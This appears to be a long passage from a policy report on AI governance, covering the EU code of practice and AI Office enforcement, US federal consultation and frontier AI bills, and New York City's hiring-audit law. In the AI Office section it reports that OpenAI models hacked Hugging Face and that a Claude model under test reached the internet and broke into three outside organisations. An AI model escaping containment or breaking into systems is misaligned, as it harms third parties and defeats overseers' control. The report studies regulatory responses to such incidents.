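The copyright measures that remain mostly concern the provider's own copying from the web. Signatories must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what automated programs may collect. Authors and publishers consider it inadequate because its designers never meant it for this purpose. But Marcelin and Apraxine point out that rights-holders had not agreed on a replacement. That probably weakened their bargaining position against companies that had already agreed on what to ask for.

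Companies also opposed outside evaluation, but the final code requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with two exceptions. A provider can go without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception could apply often while the auditing industry is small. Even so, the code goes further than SB 53, which requires no outside evaluation.

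The code is weaker than California's SB 53 on two other points. Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers, but the final text only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, and Soder and Prović doubt that this covers employees in the United States. The code also requires less public disclosure. Providers give their model documentation to the AI Office on request, and to companies that build products on the model. They must publish a summary of their safety framework only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish the framework in every case.

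### Who was in the room

The European Commission called model providers the "main addressees" of the code and invited them to workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. There is a reasonable case for these separate workshops, because the engineers who run safety tests know which tests are feasible and may speak more freely when their competitors' customers aren't listening.

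Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the other participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool where participants vote on questions, and that the AI Office normally considered the top ten. It says they could not unmute themselves or post comments during meetings, but could react with emojis. Sources told the investigators that the organisers never circulated minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to do so. The Commission said it was "ensuring transparency into these discussions".

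Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said officials told participants that only minor changes would be possible.

Google complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. But the European Partnership for Democracy counts nearly half of the participants as industry and 11% as civil society.

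These claims can be reconciled. "Industry" includes thousands of firms that buy AI models, sell content to their developers or have some other stake, while only a few dozen companies develop the models. The reported invitation list for the provider workshops had little more than 30 names, since the 15 American firms on it made up nearly half. Google was right that developers were a small minority. But headcount is a poor measure of influence, because it counts a company invited to the provider workshops the same as a novelist who listened on mute.

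Figures on lobbying meetings give a rough check. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 84 of them, civil society for twelve and academics for one. The count draws on the Commission's own disclosures, so the group's sympathies matter less than usual. But it predates the code and leaves out the more junior officials who do much of the daily work. No comparably complete count exists for the months when the code was drafted.

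Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, in the final weeks of drafting, the Commission gave a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, which lends the claim some weight, but the article gives no dates and does not name the attendees.

The AI Office had hired three outside organisations to help run the process, all with ties to model providers. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award. The second belonged to Accenture, which works with several of the large developers. The third, a think tank called CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and summarised comments, which goes beyond clerical work but stops short of writing rules. Christoph Demmke,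 a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may still be a political problem.

The evidence that access was unequal is strong. There is also good evidence that access changed the text on discrimination and copyright, where the drafts moved toward what the companies had asked for in writing. The evidence is weaker for the code as a whole, because outside evaluation stayed in and Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", refused to sign the final version.

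Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires an independent account of the public interest. Critics in Brussels can meet this requirement more easily than those in Sacramento, because elected legislators had already written fundamental rights into the Act. The Brussels critics can at least argue that the chairs moved away from a standard the public's representatives had set.

### Experts and the democratic deficit

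Equal access for all thousand participants might not have made the code democratic. Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that the AI Act leaves important value choices to technical standards, voluntary codes of conduct and regulatory sandboxes (schemes where companies test products under a regulator's supervision). In all three, experts and firms decide what counts as fair or acceptably safe, and the people affected have few ways to take part, challenge decisions or obtain a remedy. Unver thinks the Act mainly provides the legitimacy that comes from rules working well, rather than the legitimacy that comes from participation.

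Unver's argument concerns codes of conduct for low-risk AI systems, so it needs some adjustment here. The code for general-purpose models involved far more participants than a typical standards committee, and it rests on binding law backed by fines. But the criticism about deliberation still applies well, because people who can only vote on each other's questions are not really deliberating. The criticism about accountability does too, because the AI Office and a board of member-state representatives judged whether the finished code was adequate, and neither the European Parliament nor any national parliament voted on it.

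Soder and Prović defend the method because traditional standards bodies offer the public little say and charge participation fees that can keep smaller organisations out. They argue that independent experts who sift comments from a broad forum could be more open and still produce something an engineer can use. They accept the risk of tokenism, where organisers invite people mainly for appearance. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more enthusiastic and describes the process as a "playbook for democratically making decisions about AI", but it also calls for the AI Office to help produce a public report on what went wrong.

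The case for expert drafting is convincing on how to test a model, since a citizens' panel is unlikely to improve the calculation of a safety margin. The case is much less convincing on which harms companies must test for. Whether discrimination belongs on a mandatory list alongside nuclear weapons is largely a question of values, on which 13 scientists and lawyers have no special authority. Unver's proposed reforms for standards, such as reserving places for public-interest representatives and publishing records of deliberation, would have helped most in choosing those harms.

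### Signatures and the Digital Omnibus

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's Joel Kaplan said that the code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe.

Meta must obey the Act even if it opts out of the code, so the European Partnership for Democracy goes too far in objecting that Meta can opt out "without consequence". But even signatories faced little pressure in the code's first year. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the Commission's assurance that it would treat signatories who fell short that year as acting in good faith.

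Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was not using all the power it had. Under the original Act, it could approve the code through an implementing act, a legal instrument that would have given the code general validity across the EU, including for companies that had not signed it. The Commission never used this power, and in July 2026 legislators removed it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Their stated reason was that such codes have "limited legal effect". A company that follows the code is not presumed to comply with the Act. Only formal standards, for which the code is a temporary substitute, can create that presumption. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

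The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule but delayed those for high-risk uses. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, and now has until 2 December 2027. Makers of AI in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Legislators said they delayed these duties mainly because technical standards were missing and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026.

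This was largely a failure of state capacity, but industry had also been asking for a pause. In July 2025, chief executives of large European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop", and the applicant-ranking rules have been delayed by sixteen months. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo believes the Act overregulates and wanted legislators to fix it, so the delay disappointed people on both sides of the argument. Parts of the Omnibus are stricter than the original Act. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and extends the AI Office's powers over products built on a company's own model.

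### The AI Office's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Access to a model can extend to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* These powers are much stronger than California's under SB 53.

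Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that the office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of whom work on AI safety. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise on enforcement (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The chairs of the code expected its safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 companies at a time, so 40 specialists is not obviously too few. Legislators were still worried enough to write into the Omnibus that the office should have adequate resources and enough permanent technical experts.

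The first cases concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a hack that fell below California's reporting threshold. In the other, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing reached the internet and broke into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the office's first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients.

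On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company has yet been found to have broken the rules.

The cases may fail before they get that far, because the Act exempts research and both models escaped during tests. Lawyers quoted in October doubted for this reason that the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources countered that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The code supports this argument a little, since both companies signed it and it commits signatories to assess risks at set points during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law's reach. If the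 lawyers are right, the EU and California will have made a similar mistake, by writing rules for harm to the public that do not cover accidents in the laboratory.

Europeans outside these institutions have limited ways to press the matter. The Commission opened several reporting tools in August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Anyone can complain about an AI product that the AI Office supervises, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially. The dedicated channel for complaints about the underlying models is for companies that build on them.

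In the EU, uptake and enactment succeeded. Implementation has begun but has not yet produced a ruling or a fine. Correction has so far worked better for legislators than for the people these models affect.

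## The United States government: how researchers were consulted on AI, 2023 to 2026

In California and Brussels, expert advice led to rules that are now in force. U.S. senators and federal agencies also heard from hundreds of researchers after 2023, but Congress has not passed a general law on AI. In December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images, real or AI-made, published without the subject's consent. Congress also put provisions on military and intelligence uses of AI into that year's defence bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

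### Senator Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, with more than 150 participants in total. The first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and OpenAI's Sam Altman, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers, among them Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems. Later sessions covered subjects such as work, elections, copyright and national security.

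The press and the public could not attend. Defenders of closed meetings usually say they let senators ask basic questions without performing for the cameras. A 1972 law generally requires federal agencies' advisory committees to meet in public and keep minutes, but it does not apply to Congress.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected before the forums began. In a June 2023 letter to Schumer, written with the youth organisation Encode Justice, they supported bipartisan legislation but asked for public hearings, release of the briefing materials, and a hearing for people directly affected by badly designed AI systems. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could check what the executives told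 them, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. Schumer's office did publish written statements from many of the guests, so we know roughly what they came to say, but not what the senators asked or which answers persuaded them.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on the forums. It called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI and left most regulatory questions to Senate committees. Hickok and Rotenberg read it as emphasising new funding and offering little on guardrails. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data all failed to become law. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg reply that the secrecy contributed, because the press and the public understood little about the proposals or the need to act.

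The evidence does not fully support this reply. The Senate's rules committee approved several election bills at an open meeting in May 2024, and they still stalled on the Senate floor. Hickok and Rotenberg have a stronger case about the missing record. The committee in Sacramento traced experts' advice for SB 53, but nobody can do the same for Schumer's roadmap, so an outsider cannot tell whether its emphasis on money came from the experts or from the executives.

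### The consortium at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It has almost no power to compel companies, which is one reason they are willing to work with it. After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute, and in February 2024 it added a consortium so that outsiders could contribute.

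The consortium started with 200 members, according to BigDATAwire's *Feds Launch AI Safety Institute and Consortium to Set AI Rules* (2024), and grew to more than 280 organisations. NIST's *AISIC Member List* (2024) includes Microsoft, Meta, JPMorgan Chase and the arms maker Northrop Grumman, but also New York University, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the New York Public Library. Judging by this list, the consortium was more varied than the group that wrote California's report.

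Members signed a research agreement with NIST and joined working groups. The five groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. Members supplied expertise and comments, but NIST's staff decided what went into the resulting guidance, and companies did not have to follow it.

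Some members wanted NIST to consider more than the software. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2026) defines a sociotechnical perspective as one that views society and technology together as a single system. For example, an engineer might measure how often a program wrongly flags a benefit claim, while a sociotechnical researcher would also study whether caseworkers feel able to overrule it. Chen and Metcalf's employer, the New York research institute Data & Society, specialises in such work. In February 2024, it told NIST in a comment that these methods can expose discrimination in ways that purely quantitative testing cannot, and asked NIST to use them in its guidance on generative AI (Data & Society, 2024). In a policy brief that May, it asked officials to draw on the humanities and social sciences as well as engineering.

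NIST's officials listened to researchers and civil society, but one participant's account suggests that this did not lead to much. In September 2024, academics and civil society leaders gave the institute's leaders feedback at a session in Princeton, which the hosts wrote up in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024). Serena Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, had attended the November 2023 workshop at which NIST first proposed its working groups, including one called "Society and Technology". In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Oduro recalls asking NIST to have every group deal with civil society's concerns, since bias can arise in evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic content. NIST did not act on the request, and it turned the "Society and Technology" group into the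 one on safety and security.

None of the five groups on the final list has society as its subject, which supports Oduro's claim, even though she has a stake in the matter and NIST may have had practical reasons for the change.

### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias".

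On 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older name remains in use. Lutnick told the centre to assess the capabilities of American and foreign AI, look for security threats, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. He also told it to serve as "industry's primary point of contact". Oduro contrasts this with the old institute's mission of working with academics and civil society as well as companies. The consortium still had its 280 members in June 2025, but she found it hard to imagine that future collaboration would succeed.

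Voters had elected a president who promised to repeal Biden's order, so the change was an exercise of democratic control. The change was easy to make because Biden had acted by executive order and Congress had never voted on the institute's mission. More than a year of researchers' work depended on who was president.

### A private network for officials

The Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, which Data & Society leads, is much less formal. It connects more than 500 scholars, practitioners and officials from federal, state and local government. Its staff match officials with experts, organise peer learning and provide analysis at short notice to governors' offices, state attorneys general, agencies and legislators.

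Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* explains that officials seldom stop having to represent their institution, so in public they recite talking points and share little. The Collaborative therefore holds private events, where officials can admit to being puzzled and describe the practical obstacles to changing anything.

That is close to the case for Schumer's closed forums, and a technology company could make the same case for a private dinner with regulators. The Collaborative's organisers say openly that they want justice, equity and accountability to shape technology policy in place of corporate interests. Privacy is easier to defend when an agency's staff are learning about a subject than when senators are deciding what a law should contain. If the agency later proposes a binding regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and take comments, but not every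 decision requires this. An agency can often buy software without consulting the public.

There is little evidence yet of what the Collaborative has changed. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the federal consumer finance regulator, says in a statement on Data & Society's website that it offers access to top researchers unlike anything in Meyer's more than ten years of work in government and technology regulation. But Meyer sits on the Collaborative's steering committee and doesn't cite any particular decision that it changed.

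### Why plainer summaries are not enough

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) uses the consortium and the Collaborative as its two case studies. It challenges the most common advice to researchers who want to influence policy, which is to "translate" their findings for officials. That advice follows from the communication explanation for the gap.

Oduro and colleagues argue that getting research into policy depends on building relationships and coping with the "uneven terrain" where academics, policymakers and practitioners meet, as well as on simplifying communication. They see the split between technical and sociotechnical research as part of the same problem, because companies and regulators often keep the two apart.

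They know both venues from the inside. Oduro took part in NIST's opening workshop, Meyer is a co-author, and another co-author, Charley Johnson, leads the Collaborative (DFRLab, *Charley Johnson*). Their involvement let them see more than most outsiders could, but it also gives them a reason to think well of relationships, which are what the Collaborative offers.

Oduro's experience at NIST counts against the communication explanation and in favour of power or values. Her request was short and in plain English, and there is no sign that anyone misunderstood it, so a better summary would not have helped. The case for relationships is weaker. By early 2025 many researchers had spent a year getting to know the institute's staff, but a new administration still changed the priorities. A good relationship helps an official who wants to use research, but it offers little protection when the official's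 superiors do not want to use it.

Oduro and colleagues end with recommendations about the government's existing mechanisms for bringing researchers into policymaking, which they think many academics may not know about. One major route of this kind is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a non-profit or a state or local government for up to two years without the usual hiring process (Partnership for Public Service, *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*). The Stanford legal scholars Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call this "governing by assignment" and present it as a response to a severe shortage of experts in government. One director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office joined this way, according to SIEPR's *Talent exchanges for state governments*.

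The Federation of American Scientists' *Working with academics* points out that building relationships is rarely in the job description of either officials or academics. Better writing cannot remove that obstacle, but temporarily assigning a researcher to government addresses it by making relationship-building the researcher's job.

The same route can raise suspicions of capture, because the borrowed expert can return to an employer that may still be paying their salary. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Jason Matheny, who had founded a research centre at Georgetown University, used the Act to bring one of its senior staff, Ben Buchanan, into the White House to work on AI policy. The newspaper reports that some people saw a conflict of interest because of ties to a non-profit organisation whose funder was a major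 investor in Anthropic. Such ties do not show that the advice was bad. Assignments may also reproduce the unequal access that researchers complain about elsewhere, because well-funded institutions can lend more people than poor ones.

### Did agencies carry out their orders?

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho at Stanford searched public records for evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements from the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders from Trump's first term. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

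An agency may have met a requirement without announcing it, even if outsiders cannot verify that it did. That explanation does not apply to the inventories, because their whole purpose was to inform the public.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had access to the agencies' own documents for its later reviews. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had disclosed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given complete information on every use, and the data from the other 15 had gaps or errors. In September 2024 it found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and staffing requirements in Biden's order that were due by March 2024.

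The requirements in the 2024 review were fairly easy, such as convening a council and planning how to recruit specialists. Still, the contrast with earlier failures suggests that agencies can meet their duties when the White House sets short deadlines and follows up, so those failures may have had as much to do with priorities as with skill. Trump revoked the order behind this improvement four months after the auditors' report, though his budget office kept some existing arrangements, including the inventories and the chief AI officers in each agency.

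### Attempts to override state laws

While Congress passed little, California and other states wrote their own rules, and much of the argument in Washington has been about whether federal law should override them, which is known as preemption. Supporters argue that a company releasing one model nationwide cannot reasonably build it to fifty different standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes federal opposition to state laws on frontier models to concern that overregulation would discourage AI development. Opponents of preemption answer that overriding state laws without an equally strong federal law would leave no rules at all.

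Opponents of overriding state AI laws have so far prevailed in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add an override to the defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 Trump instead used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious proposal. Their draft Great American AI Act offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also included a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls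 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the override was so broad that the bill as written was worse than nothing.

Events had made a federal law more likely. Officials had spent months dismissing the security risks, but Bullock says the White House's attitude changed markedly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On 23 July, just seven weeks after publishing their draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier-safety part as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) describes this pace as surprising. The bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency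 reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate on 16 September demanding, at minimum, binding standards set by government rather than by companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed.

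Companies were also drafting bills. In October *Politico* published one that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent legally.

### Three bills at the end of 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

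| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before any release | Government safety standards, before internal or public use |
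| Republican support | None formally; talks with Obernolte continue | None | One sponsor, Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to covering accidents such as the OpenAI hack, which California's law did not cover, because it would have officials test models before developers use them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues see delay as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

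Staffing could be just as serious a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier plan for checks before release, warns that such a requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every new model. It also questions building a private assessment industry from scratch for only about five frontier companies, since government testers might be faster and more independent. That favours the SAFE AI Act's method, provided that Congress pays for the testers, and the record of the 45 requirements is a reason not to assume it will.

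The executive branch has meanwhile acted ahead of Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California's legislators removed this kind of outside check from SB 53. The main argument for putting the practice into statute is that it rests on one administration's decisions and could be abandoned as easily as Biden's institute was.

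### The case for fewer federal limits

The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), by Daniel Castro, argues against a turn towards restrictive AI policy. Castro describes an emerging alliance between progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who distrust large technology companies. He expects it to favour moratoriums on data centres, pauses in AI development, heavy taxes on AI companies and sweeping rules on everything from model safety to competition. He accepts that some of these proposals address legitimate concerns, but thinks that together they would hold back American companies and deprive the public of much of the technology's benefit. He wants Congress to help hospitals, schools and factories adopt AI, remove unnecessary barriers to experiments, and move workers into more productive jobs.

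The argument rests on the harm done by delay, which is easy to overlook. If a rule delays a useful medical system by two years, the patients the system would have helped never find out and so don't complain, whereas the victims of a faulty system can go to a newspaper. A legislature that responds to complaints may therefore restrict too much. But the argument is stronger against a moratorium on data centres than against safety tests for a handful of companies, and Castro supports sensible safeguards, more federal money for safety research and the centre at NIST. Castro and the sponsors of the three bills disagree mostly about whether the government should be able to stop a release, and research on how to test models cannot settle how much risk is worth taking for earlier benefits.

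The federal government adopted only some of what researchers recommended. Congress has so far failed to pass a general AI law. Agencies did better at carrying out policy when the White House pressed them to. Corrections to policy have mostly consisted of one president undoing another's work.

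## New York City: a bias-audit law that few employers visibly follow

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023. It was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software, so researchers and auditors have had time to see how the requirement works. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53, Illinois won't require them of frontier developers until 2028, and Congress is still debating them.

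### From an audit method to a narrow definition

An algorithm audit compares how a program treats different groups of people. Computer scientists developed most of the methods. In a well-known example from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through three companies' face-analysis programs and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes how civil rights advocates pressed New York to regulate algorithms, first those used by the city government and later commercial hiring tools. City council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored a bill on hiring tools in early 2020. The council passed it in November 2021, and the mayor let it become law without signing it.

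New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion when they screen candidates. The council left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which published two drafts, held a hearing on each and adopted a final rule in April 2023.

Under the final rule, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and the interview and work experience 30% each. It doesn't apply if the employer gives the score and the interview 40% each, though the same software may well decide who gets the job.

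In October 2022, the law firm Proskauer told clients in *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* that the first draft of the rules already narrowed some of the law's broader wording. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments on the second draft and found that labour unions were poorly represented. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it.

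Some of the paper's researchers had commented from the civil society side, but their interviewees also complained about the definition. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. This is weaker evidence of capture than the successive drafts in Brussels, because the council had written "substantially assist" into the law and the department could not delete it. But the department could have read the phrase more broadly, and in the final rule it did widen the definition of machine learning.

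### What employers must do

Before using a covered tool, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough.

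The notice must explain how to request a different selection process. But according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the rules don't require the employer to provide one. A candidate who objects to the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere, unless another law, such as a disability law, entitles them to an accommodation.

Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Software vendors have no duties under the law, since many are outside the city's jurisdiction. This makes the auditor's job harder, because the vendor often holds the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was "our only adversarial or third party".

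### How the audit works

Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a program chooses whom to interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.67 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so for women it is 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, though this is a rule of thumb rather than a legal limit. The program would have had to select 72 women to reach 0.80. Auditors calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

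The ratio doesn't show whether the program picks people who can do the job, or whether the groups were equally qualified. It captures only one of several competing definitions of fairness, a problem Amsterdam also faced with its welfare system. Audits don't have to cover age or disability. They also don't show how human recruiters, who might have done worse, would have treated the same applicants.

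For software that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers often interview far fewer than half of the applicants. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants and nearly all of them are men.

Missing data can also change the result a great deal. Suppose another 50 women applied without stating their sex. If the program rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 60 out of 250, or 24%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 0.98. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to real audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios tested could have been below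 0.80. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. The department confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its guide for employers, that the law doesn't require any particular action based on the results. Local Law 144 does not stop an employer with a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.20, from continuing to use the tool.

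Because other laws prohibit discrimination, employers have a reason to keep a bad audit result to themselves. A published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer or prompt a federal investigation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

### What 155 students found

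Wright and colleagues ran the main early test of compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as if they were looking for work. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, checking its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed.

Among 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even the 267 with vacancies in the city at the time had published only 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Most of the sample came from a list of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

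An outsider cannot tell whether the roughly 95% of these employers with no published audit report were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance" and do not treat a missing report as proof of a violation. An employer without a report may not use hiring software at all, or may give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and hidden it, which would be a violation.

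The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed a survey said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 in two categories, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

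By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had collected 116 audits from 31 organisations. They found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. The conflict with the earlier finding is smaller than it seems, because an audit can report more than twenty ratios and needs only one below 0.80 to be counted in the 53%.

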